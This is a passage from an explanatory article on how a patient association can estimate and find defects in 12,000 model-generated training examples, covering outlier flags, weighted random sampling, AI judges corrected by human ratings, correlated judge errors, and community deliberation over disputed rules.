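A program can flag outliers without a judge. It uses an encoder (a model that turns text into a list of numbers), which places similar examples near each other. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a method that treats each list as a vector, scales the vectors to the same length, and measures the distance from each example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in a reference set. It flags examples whose distance is above a cutoff, set so that only a chosen share of the reference set exceeds it. If the association used its own 12,000 examples as the reference and chose 5%, it would get 600 flags, including oddities such as a question about deep-sea diving. But if the model got the dose rule wrong in 250 examples, those examples probably sit close together, so none of them looks unusual.

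Finally, a program can flag examples that mention little-known things, using web searches or page views to measure popularity. Models seem to handle obscure facts less reliably. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found that the gap in leading models' recall between popular and obscure facts often exceeded 25%. For the association, the obscure items might be a drug brand sold in only one country or a local disability benefit.

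No single signal is likely to be enough. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty test questions by comparing which models got each one right. A question may be faulty if models that do well elsewhere tend to fail it while weaker ones pass. They compared three such statistics and found that each flagged different questions. Checking only the questions that all three flagged revealed faults faster at first, but checking those that any of them flagged revealed more in the end. Their expert also found 16 faulty questions in a mathematics benchmark that an earlier review, guided by disagreement between models, had missed. The association can't use these statistics directly because its examples have no answer key, but it could reasonably start with examples that have several flags and work down to those with one.

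Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the 50 most strongly flagged questions. A flag's yield, the share of flagged examples that are faulty, means little without the fault rate among ordinary examples. When the researchers inspected the first 100 questions of the same mathematics benchmark, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because the grading program rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. A flag with a 60% yield would only double that rate, while a flag with a 20% yield in the association's set finds faults at 20 times the 1% rate elsewhere.

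### Two projects that read the doubtful items

Google's SCALE project used web search popularity to choose which items people would review. For *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model list up to 300 items per topic, such as dishes, festivals or landmarks, for each of 29 countries. They hypothesized that obscure items were more likely to be made up, so they ranked each list by popularity and sent the bottom 30% to native annotators. Three annotators judged whether each item belonged to their country's culture, and the project kept the item if at least one said yes.

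With seven topics, this comes to as many as 61,000 candidates, of which people checked about 18,000. Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the other 70% may contain errors. They don't report how many items the annotators rejected, and nobody checked a comparison group of popular items, so the project doesn't show whether obscure items were wrong more often. Selecting items by popularity also misses famous things placed on the wrong list. The annotators' instructions use the Eiffel Tower as an example of something that doesn't belong on a list of Italian landmarks, but it would rank so high in searches that no annotator would be asked to check it.

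The lenient rule for keeping items makes sense for culture, since a dish may be familiar in only one region, but it would be a poor rule for advice about doses. If each reader wrongly approves a bad example 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three will approve it 27% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues used model failures to look for errors in their own benchmark. An automated pipeline, built on another Gemini model, had produced about 2,200 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. Following the approach of Nahum and colleagues, they flagged a fact if four leading models all got at least one of the same questions about it wrong, since such a question may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. People read all 237 flagged facts (10.7% of the total) and removed 43 (18% of those flagged). The researchers then examined 50 facts on which three of the four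 models had answered incorrectly, and found three errors.

The drop from 18% to 6% suggests that the flag ranks facts by how doubtful they are. It is also some evidence for Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that the rest of the benchmark is cleaner. But three errors in 50 is compatible with a rate from about 1% to 17%, and most of the models still found those 50 facts hard. The check included no random sample of the facts that the models answered correctly. If an answer key were wrong and the models made the same mistake, their answers would have been marked correct and nobody would have read the question. This is more plausible because two of the four models were Geminis, like the one that wrote the questions. Reading another 100 unflagged facts, chosen at random, would have largely settled whether the rest of the benchmark is cleaner.

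### Errors that no flag catches

The same gap arises if the association judges its whole set by its flagged examples. If 20% of the 1,200 flagged examples are defective, that is 240 defects, or 2% of the full set. The overall rate is 2% if none of the other 10,800 examples are defective, 2.9% if 1% of them are, and 6.5% if 5% are. Members who read only flagged examples couldn't tell these cases apart. Klie and colleagues note that programs that detect labelling errors reduce the work of finding mistakes but produce a biased sample, so random sampling remains the better way to estimate an error rate.

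This would matter less if the flags caught nearly everything. The main reason to doubt it is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

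$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

Three judges supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. Combining different kinds of AI judges may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

When every model makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to measure, and the judges may all be confident. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three language tasks, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one, though some of those items may just have been unusually hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it shares the mistake,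 and that it especially overrates models from its own developer. If the model that wrote the association's examples misread the rule about members being the experts on their own bodies, a judge from the same family may well misread it the same way.

A more varied panel helps. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller, less accurate open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But variety probably won't help with every kind of error. Truong, Tu and colleagues warn that purely numerical signals may miss cultural ambiguity, and they relied on a native Thai speaker to find many of the faults in a Thai exam. Similarly, the models may all fail to flag answers that call members "sufferers".

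### Keep a random sample and weight the readings

Members can best answer this objection by reading some unflagged examples too, chosen at random. They might then find errors that every model missed. They can also estimate the overall defect rate, even though they read a much larger share of the flagged examples, as long as they know each example's chance of selection.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is a defect and 0 if it isn't, so the total number of defects is $T = \sum_i y_i$. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the sampling plan selects example $i$, and let $R_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The estimate divides each defect that readers find by its chance of selection:

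$$\hat T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i\, y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The average value of $R_i$ over many repeated draws is $\pi_i$, so

$$E[\hat T] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i\, y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = T$$

An example with a 1-in-108 chance of selection counts as 108 examples in the estimate. The estimate is right on average, however good or bad the flags are, as long as $\pi_i$ is above zero for every example. Reading only flagged examples breaks this condition. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the pair who published it in 1952.

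Suppose members read 200 of the 1,200 flagged examples, so each has a 1-in-6 chance of selection, and 100 of the 10,800 others, which have a 1-in-108 chance. They find 40 defects among the flagged examples and one among the rest. The estimate is

$$\frac{40 \times 6 + 1 \times 108}{12{,}000} = \frac{348}{12{,}000} = 2.9\%$$

The raw count, 41 defects in 300 readings, would have suggested nearly 14%.

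The estimate's weak point is the single unflagged defect, which accounts for 108 of the 348. More than a third of the time, a sample of 100 unflagged examples would contain no defects, and the estimate would fall to 2.0%. If the sample contained two, the estimate would rise to 3.8%. Members should therefore publish a margin of error, which they can narrow by reading fewer flagged examples and more unflagged ones.

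| How members spend 300 readings | Defects they find, on average | Approximate 95% margin for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random from the whole set | 9 | ±1.9 points |
| 300 flagged | 60 | no estimate |
| 200 flagged, 100 unflagged | 41 | ±1.8 points |
| 100 flagged, 200 unflagged | 22 | ±1.4 points |

The margins are rough because the usual approximation works poorly with so few defects. Both mixed plans do better than the plain random sample on both measures, as long as the flags are about as good as assumed here.

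Pinterest, the image-sharing company, uses a version of this every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Each item has a risk score $s_j$ rather than a yes-or-no flag, and its chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by $s_j + \epsilon$. The small constant $\epsilon$ means that even the safest-looking item can be selected. The system uses the risk score only to choose items, not to label them. Across three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times what sampling by views alone produced. AI judges do most of the labelling and people check a portion, so this is evidence about the sampling rather than about human review.

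Dobi and colleagues also simulated a decline in the quality of the risk score. The estimates stayed accurate, but their margins of error grew by 27% with moderate decline and 63% with severe decline. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, nearly tripled the margin because most readings went to a few high-scoring items and any violation found elsewhere carried a very large weight.

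Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, reached a related conclusion with human ratings of model answers. Reading more in some score bands than in others sometimes improved estimates a lot, but it made them worse when people's opinions varied more than confident scores suggested. They suggest starting with stratified sampling by score band, using proportional allocation. This suits a community that mainly wants to know the defect rate, but one that mainly wants to find defects to fix should read more of the flagged examples and accept a wider margin of error.

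The association can do a fair amount of both. If it already reads 226 random examples for its acceptance rule, reading another 100 from the flagged group takes an hour and a quarter and raises the expected number of defects found from about seven to about 27. Only the random 226 should count towards acceptance, but the weighted estimate can use all 326. Members should also report and fix bad examples they come across while browsing, but examples picked this way have to stay out of the estimate because their chance of selection is unknown.

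## Let AI judges read everything and have people check the judges

Random sampling and directed reading both leave most of the 12,000 examples unread. An AI judge can rate all of them against the 24 rules at very little cost. If members also rate a few hundred of the same examples, they can measure how often the judge is wrong and correct for it.

AI judges are most attractive for finding rare faults. In the earlier calculation, members had to read for 33 hours to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12 answers that tell a member to double a dose. A judge can search the whole set for such answers, and if it marks 40, members can check those in half an hour. This won't show how many the judge missed, so members could also plant some known ones, as with human readers, and count how many it marks.

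Supporters of AI judges disagree about what the human ratings are for. Some use them to test the judge, and let it replace people if it passes. Others keep the human ratings as the standard and use the judge's ratings only to extract more information from them.

### Replacing people after a test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) pointed out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers in medicine, psychology and social science were already using models' labels without any standard way to decide whether those labels could replace people's. Their test needs people to label only a modest set of examples, but the same people have to label all of them, which rarely suits volunteers.

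*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its procedure draws a random set of examples, collects labels from at least three people for each, and measures how well the labels agree. It then replaces one person's label on each example with the judge's and measures agreement again. After many repetitions, the judge passes if the swap reliably lowers agreement by no more than a small margin. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original level. If members' agreement is 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement may rise from 0.4 to 0.44, so agreement with the judge included may fall to 0.56.

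Judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. Often, about 100 examples were enough. Having three people read each one would take the association just under four hours.

The test doesn't suit the association's problem well, though. If about 3% of its examples are defects, 100 random ones contain about three, and the judge's result depends on those three. Members could test the judge on flagged examples instead, but they would then learn little from a pass about the unflagged ones.

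Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects more generally to replacing human raters with AI judges. The usual practice is to collect expert ratings on a convenient sample, check that the judge agrees well enough, and then rely on the judge alone. But high agreement doesn't show that the judge is rating the same thing as the experts, and agreement can vary a lot within one task. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. The practice also wastes the human ratings by not using them after the check.

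### Keeping the human ratings in the estimate

Kim, who writes about clinical uses of AI, proposes a two-stage design. The judge rates every item, people rate a random subsample, and the final estimate uses both. Let $f_i$ be the verdict that the judge's rating predicts for example $i$, and $y_i$ the members' verdict, with 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise. As before, $\pi_i$ is the chance that members read the example, and $R_i$ is 1 if they do. The estimated defect rate is

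$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average over the whole set. The second corrects it with the judge's errors on the examples that members read, using the inverse-probability weights that the previous section applied to defects. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because it works if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The association sets the selection probabilities itself, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

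Suppose the judge marks 600 of the 12,000 examples as defects, or 5%. Members read 300 at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could sway them. The results are:

| | Members call it a defect | Members call it fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks it | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Judge passes it | 2 | 286 | 288 |

The members found defects in 3% of the sample, and the judge marked 4% of the same sample as defective. The judge marked 5% of the whole set, so the simplest correction subtracts the difference of one percentage point and gives an estimate of 4%. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it and compares it with alternatives. The estimate is higher than the members' rate because, by chance, the judge marked a smaller share of the sample than of the whole set.

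That version gives the judge's marks full weight, although only seven of the 12 checked were right. A tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For yes-or-no verdicts, this amounts to applying the defect rates found in the checked sample to the whole set. Seven-twelfths of the 600 marked examples, or 350, are probably defects, as are two in 288 of the other 11,400, or about 79. The total is 3.6% of the set. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no other method of this general kind is more precise in large samples.

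An older method from medicine estimates how often the judge catches a real defect and how often it correctly passes a good example, then uses both rates to correct the overall share of examples the judge flags. With these numbers it gives 4.3%, but the estimate of how often the judge catches defects rests on just nine defects. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is less precise in large samples than even the simple correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also models the judge's two error rates, but confines them to a plausible range estimated from the human labels, accepting some bias in exchange for steadier estimates. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

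All these methods need a sample size fixed beforehand. Members may want to stop as soon as the estimate looks precise enough, but ordinary margins of error don't account for stopping early. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever members stop reading.

### How many human ratings the judge saves

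Kim's main contribution is a formula for planning the reading. Let $n^*$ be the number of human ratings that would give the precision the association wants if it had no judge. Let $\rho^2$ be the squared correlation between people's ratings and what the judge's ratings predict, which Kim estimates with the $R^2$ from a pilot. If the judge rates $N$ examples and people rate a share $\pi$ of them, the design is precise enough when

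$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the human ratings. It cancels, and solving for the number of human ratings, $n = \pi N$, gives

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

In Kim's example, an investigator wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has a judge with an $R^2$ of 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough. If it rates the association's 12,000 examples, the number falls only to 61. However many examples the judge rates, reaching this precision takes at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ human ratings, which here is 60. Only more human ratings can reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation the judge doesn't predict.

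| $\rho^2$ | Human ratings needed, 2,000 judged | Human ratings needed, 12,000 judged | Minimum, however many judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 182 | 181 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 141 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 21 | 20 |

*Human ratings needed for the precision of 200, calculated from Kim's formula.*

The amount of reading a judge saves depends almost entirely on the squared correlation, $\rho^2$, which can be low even when the judge agrees with people on nearly every example. In the association's sample of 300, the judge and the members agreed on 293 examples, or 98%. But a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 97%, and $\rho^2$ is only about 0.44. With the judge's help, members would need to read about 170 examples to get the precision that 300 would give without it. That would save roughly an hour and a half, which is welcome, but members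 would still do more than half of the reading.

Members also have to estimate $\rho^2$ from a pilot. If the pilot overestimates it, they will read too few examples and end up with a wider margin than they planned. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

A judge is usually better at some rules than others, and having people read more where it is weak saves a little work. In one of Kim's examples, there are two groups of 500 items, and the judge's $R^2$ is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To get the precision of 200 ratings, people need to rate at least 94 items, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Reading both groups at the same rate would take about 101. A bad split adds far more work than a good one saves. If people read 150 items from the first group and 45 from the second, they do more than twice the necessary work. The saving from the best split reached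 12.9% when the judge was very good in one group and nearly useless in the other (0.8 against 0.1), but was just over 2% when the gap was moderate (0.6 against 0.3).

The association may not need a correction formula. Liu and colleagues recommend dividing the data into bands by the judge's score and sampling each band in proportion to its size. With ten bands, even the best possible fixed linear correction reduced mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the sampling had already used most of the judge's information. Reading more in some bands than in others had much larger effects, from halving the error to raising it by 72% across 19 question-answering systems. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top band were almost perfect, so the allocation rule cut human readings there from 25 to five, even though people had approved only 77% of that band.

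The association could therefore read the same share of each of perhaps five or ten bands, but it shouldn't also split each band by rule. That would spread a few hundred readings over 120 or 240 cells, and Liu and colleagues found that 40 cells did worse than 20 with only 100 labels.

### A corrected rate leaves the defects in place

The correction fixes the average but doesn't change any individual verdict. If the association deletes the 600 examples that the judge marked, it removes about 350 defects and 250 good examples, and leaves about 79 defects behind. The remaining set would have a defect rate of about 0.7%, but those defects are the kind that the judge can't recognise, and the deleted good examples may have something in common, such as bluntness. Members could recover the good examples by reading all 600, which takes seven and a half hours, but this wouldn't reveal the defects that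 the judge missed.

So a poor judge can still be used for estimation, but filtering requires a good one. Most of the evidence on how well AI judges recognise what a community would reject concerns language and culture.

### Do judges notice what members would?

*JuICE* (2026) tested whether AI judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in stories, creative ideas and how-to advice. Models wrote 1,050 responses for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two AI judges independently marked errors in each response, and native speakers then checked the marks. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors. The study involved 44 native speakers. In one error, an Indonesian story treats the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

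The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.51. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted themselves. Some of the judges' false alarms may be real errors that the native speakers missed or couldn't agree on, so the scores are probably somewhat too low.

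The difference between error types matters more to the association than the scores themselves. The six best models found between 36% and 72% of straightforward language mistakes, but only 19% to 31% of errors where cultural context was missing. An answer that leaves out something every member would expect is similar to an error of missing cultural context. Giving one open model definitions and examples of each error type increased the share of subtler errors it found by 6.8 percentage points, but the model also raised more false alarms, and its F1 score hardly changed.

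*JuICE* also shows that raw agreement can be misleading. When judging whether a single sentence contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time but found only 24% of the faulty sentences. Its precision was 77%, which implies that about 18% of sentences were faulty, so a judge that marked every sentence correct would have been right about 82% of the time. The same figures imply a $\rho^2$ of about 0.14. By Kim's formula, a judge like that reduces the number of human ratings needed from 200 to about 173.

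A community's tastes may be harder still to predict. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) took 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and asked models which ones the community had valued. A comment counted as valued if its votes put it in the community's top 5%, and as unvalued if they put it in the bottom 70%. A model's score was the chance that it ranked a valued comment above an unvalued one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when it also saw a description of the community and the comment being replied to. Much smaller models trained on each community's own votes scored 0.74.

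With plain prompts, the general-purpose models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities had valued. They tended to misclassify short, joking or profane comments as low-effort. A judge with the same bias might reject the blunt answers that the association's members prefer.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, votes depend on timing and visibility as well as quality, and the models had no written rules to apply. Goyal and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, all much weaker than current models. The finding about training is more likely to hold for newer models, but the association would struggle to use it because the local models learned from up to 4,000 labelled comments per community, and 4,000 readings would take members 50 hours.

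*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes the case closest to the association's own data, a synthetic training set of 9.5 million items in 13 Indian languages and English. Native speakers and GPT-4o rated the same 2,000 generated items in five of the languages, using the same three-point scales. They agreed on 96% to 98% of ratings for toxicity, but only 45% to 60% for qualities such as fluency and whether a character stayed consistent through a conversation.

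The high figure is weak evidence that the judge can spot problematic content. In a check of 500 items, people found such content in just one, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them almost perfectly. Most of the disagreement behind the low figure probably came from GPT-4o marking down text that native speakers found natural, since they gave top marks to nearly everything. If the association had filtered its data with that judge, it would have thrown away many good examples.

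Newer judges have the same trouble with some communities' stories. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities scored 199 AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes. The paper compared their scores with those of five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6. For Luo stories from Kenya, the correlation between judges' and people's scores was 0.82 to 0.89. For AmaXhosa stories from South Africa, no judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with people's. For Xichangana stories from Mozambique, the judges scored 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale. The judges had the scoring guide but no examples of how each community had applied it.

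A judge that is always 40 points too generous can still be useful, because a small sample read by the association's members reveals the gap and the correction removes it. If a judge's scores are unrelated to members' scores, though, members have to read as much as they would without it. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports something close to this for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The judges' ratings of language quality had a correlation of only 0.16 with native speakers' ratings, which could easily be chance. The judges even rated a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much newer model that native speakers rated far higher.

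Stronger models have appeared since all these tests, and their scores may well be better. But the Luo and AmaXhosa results differed even though the judges and instructions were the same, so a community can't infer its own $\rho^2$ from another community's result. It has to rate some examples itself to estimate $\rho^2$.

### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

The most common objection to AI judges is that they are models grading the output of other models, and sometimes their own. Besides sharing the generator's misreadings, a judge from the same model family may prefer that family's writing style, and most of the recent research concerns this preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests models on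 child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own families. Detailed criteria don't remove the bias, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and neither does more reasoning.

Other results conflict with this. After subtracting human ratings, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of three generators. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked their own answers down. Some judges do have the bias, but its size and even its direction vary by model, so the association can't correct for it with a published figure.

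Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a strong preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Changing the judge won't help with wording that every model treats as natural, which may include "sufferers".

Human ratings can measure the bias, whatever its cause. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) calculates how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. It combines the results across languages for each criterion and finds a positive bias in most cases. The association can use a simpler method and include the difference in its correction whenever a judge passes an example that members reject, whether the cause is a shared misreading, a preference for model-written prose or plain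 error.

This protects individual rules only if members read some examples from each rule. Suppose the generator misread the dose rule in half of its 500 examples and the judge passes them all. In the 16-reading test described earlier, members would find about eight defects the judge missed, and would know not to trust it on that rule. Less frequent misses are harder to catch. If the judge missed defects in 10% of a rule's examples, there would be almost a one-in-five chance that 16 readings included none of them.

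The same goes for groups of members. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group, because the test compares it with a typical rater from the whole pool. They propose running the test separately within each group. The association might run separate tests for patients and for the relatives who care for them. With 100 examples and three readers per example, each group would need about 300 readings, which may be too many for a group with only a few active members.

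If patients and carers disagree about whether an answer breaks a rule, Kim's correction can't determine who is right, because it treats the human rating as the truth and assumes one rater per item. The "true" defect rate then depends on which member read each answer.

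## Review as deliberation: disagreement, voting and revising the rules

Suppose two members of the association read an answer that repeats the package leaflet's advice to take a missed tablet late. One member calls it a defect, because taking a tablet late changes the dose schedule. The other passes it, because the advice comes from the leaflet. A tally would record one verdict or the other. On the deliberative view, the disagreement is the valuable result, because the association has learned that its members never agreed on what "change a dose" means.

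People can easily agree on a short rule while picturing different cases. The generated examples include cases nobody pictured, and when members dislike what a rule implies for one of them, either the rule or their first reaction may need to change. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for communities designing their own chatbots, connects this to reflective equilibrium, the political philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit. Counting defects assumes the rules are finished. If they aren't, an exact defect rate measures the wrong thing, and members might learn more from arguing over 40 examples than from silently marking 226.

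### Twelve Wikipedia editors and 757 edits

The closest working model is Wikibench, which Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built with and for volunteer editors of English Wikipedia. The editors judged real changes to articles to create a dataset for evaluating AI tools that detect vandalism. Wikibench is therefore evidence about how a community can judge examples together, and only indirectly about synthetic training data.

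Under the earlier system, Wikilabels, one volunteer labelled each edit alone. In Wikibench, any editor can label an edit as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith, and can mark the label as low-confidence. Nobody else can change this individual label. Each edit also has a primary label, meant to express the group's view. The first individual label sets it, and after that anyone can change it. The software never sets it by majority, because Wikipedia's editors hold that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". If someone's label differs from the primary one, a message invites them to discuss it on the edit's talk page.

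A disagreement score helps editors find the edits most worth discussing. It is the standard deviation of the individual labels:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of labels and $x_i$ is 1 for one verdict and −1 for the other, or 0.5 and −0.5 if the editor is unsure. If three editors are all confident and one disagrees with the other two, the score is 0.94. If the dissenting editor is unsure, it falls to 0.71.

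In a one-week study of Wikibench, 12 editors built a dataset of 757 edits, 57% of which were labelled by at least two people. To test the labels, the researchers took 90 edits that already had labels from Wikilabels, deliberately including many likely to cause argument. The two systems' labels differed on 33. Five other editors then labelled those 33 from scratch, discussing them as they would discuss an article, and their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than Wikilabels'. This is encouraging, but the study doesn't show how much the discussion added, because it compares a group with a single labeller. Three people voting without discussion might also have done better than one.

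The editors also rewrote the definition of "damaging" after a dispute over one edit, which the researchers hadn't expected. Early in the week, someone labelled an edit that had added more links to an article already full of them. One editor said that too many links make text hard to read, while another agreed that there were too many but didn't think this damaged the article. The argument moved from that edit's talk page to the page for the whole project. In the original definition, the label only indicated whether an edit caused damage. Under the new one, labellers had to compare the article before and after the edit, ignore what else the editor could have improved, and treat an edit that made no difference as not damaging.

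The group also later decided to exclude labelled edits that Wikipedia's administrators had hidden from public view, so that anyone could inspect everything in the dataset.

The editors' finished labels changed the result of a comparison between two tools. Wikipedia's developers had built a new tool to replace an older one, ORES, and trained the new tool to predict which edits people would undo. They reported that it did this better than ORES in almost every scenario. But ORES did better when tested against the editors' labels, with a 0.84 chance of ranking a damaging edit above a harmless one, compared with 0.79 for the new tool. People undo edits for many reasons besides damage, and in one case a vandal had kept undoing an edit that removed vandalism.

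### Four causes of a split vote

The association could treat every split vote as a reason to talk, but talking takes time and doesn't always help. A split can have four causes, each of which calls for something different:

- Someone read carelessly and missed that the answer tells a member to double a dose. A second reading should settle it, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the earlier verdicts.
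- The example is ambiguous. A member asks, "I took two, is that all right?" without naming the drug, so nobody can tell whether a reassuring answer is safe. Members should drop it.
- The rule is unclear, as with the leaflet's advice on missed tablets. Members should rewrite the rule and have the model generate its examples again.
- Members want different things. Some want the model to raise life expectancy when a question hints at it, and others want it to wait until someone asks outright. The association should keep both views on record, because better wording won't make either group change its mind.

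Confidence ratings help distinguish the causes of disagreement. In Wikibench, most edits with several labels had low disagreement and high confidence. Kuo and colleagues suggest that high disagreement with low confidence points to ambiguity, while high disagreement with high confidence more likely reflects a real difference in perspective. One edit of the second kind broke a style guideline about links but arguably made the text easier to read. The signals aren't conclusive, since a careless reader can be very confident.

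A second method is to ask two questions about each example. In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), university students wrote rules for using AI in their courses. For each case, students recorded whether the current rule would allow it and voted separately on whether the course should allow it. If most would allow something that the rule forbade, the software suggested rewriting the rule. If most were unsure, it made no suggestion, because they needed to discuss the case first.

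The association could ask reviewers both "Does this answer follow our rules as written?" and "Would you want the model to give it?" If an answer calls members "sufferers", a reviewer might say yes to the first question and no to the second. This would show that a rule is missing, although the answer isn't a defect under the current rules.

PolicyCraft's results suggest that working through cases helps people agree on rules. In each of two classes, the researchers randomly assigned students to the full system or a version without the tools for cases. In one class, 74% of the rules written with the full system got majority support from the group that wrote them, against 23% with the simpler version. In the other class, the figures were 73% and 37%. But there were only four groups, two of the researchers taught the classes, and only the full system had AI assistants. Students from outside the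 classes didn't rate the full system's rules as significantly better than the others. Some found them clearer about what was allowed, and others found them too long to keep track of.

Sometimes the verdicts alone show that a rule is unclear. For *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two native speakers in each of seven languages checked 120 randomly chosen synthetic questions and answers. One criterion was whether the question made sense on its own. In Arabic, French and Portuguese, one reader passed every question and the other passed only about 85%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to different interpretations of the criterion. Careless readers would probably have made mistakes in both directions, but in each of these languages the same reader was stricter in every disagreement. The paper reports the average pass rate, about 93%. In the association's terms, though,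 the defect rate was either zero or about 15%, depending on what the rule meant.

Agreement can hide the same problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating model answers sometimes gave the same score for different reasons. Members should therefore briefly explain their decisions on some of the examples they all pass, as well as on those they dispute.

Discussion matters less when readers are checking facts. In *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), 27 annotators from eight Southeast Asian countries checked generated reasoning questions that depended on local knowledge, such as knowing that a Golden Pillow is a Thai variety of durian. Agreement scores were 0.96 or higher in every round, and a majority vote was enough to settle the final labels. The annotators still changed nearly 9% of the labels.

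### The voting rule sets the defect rate

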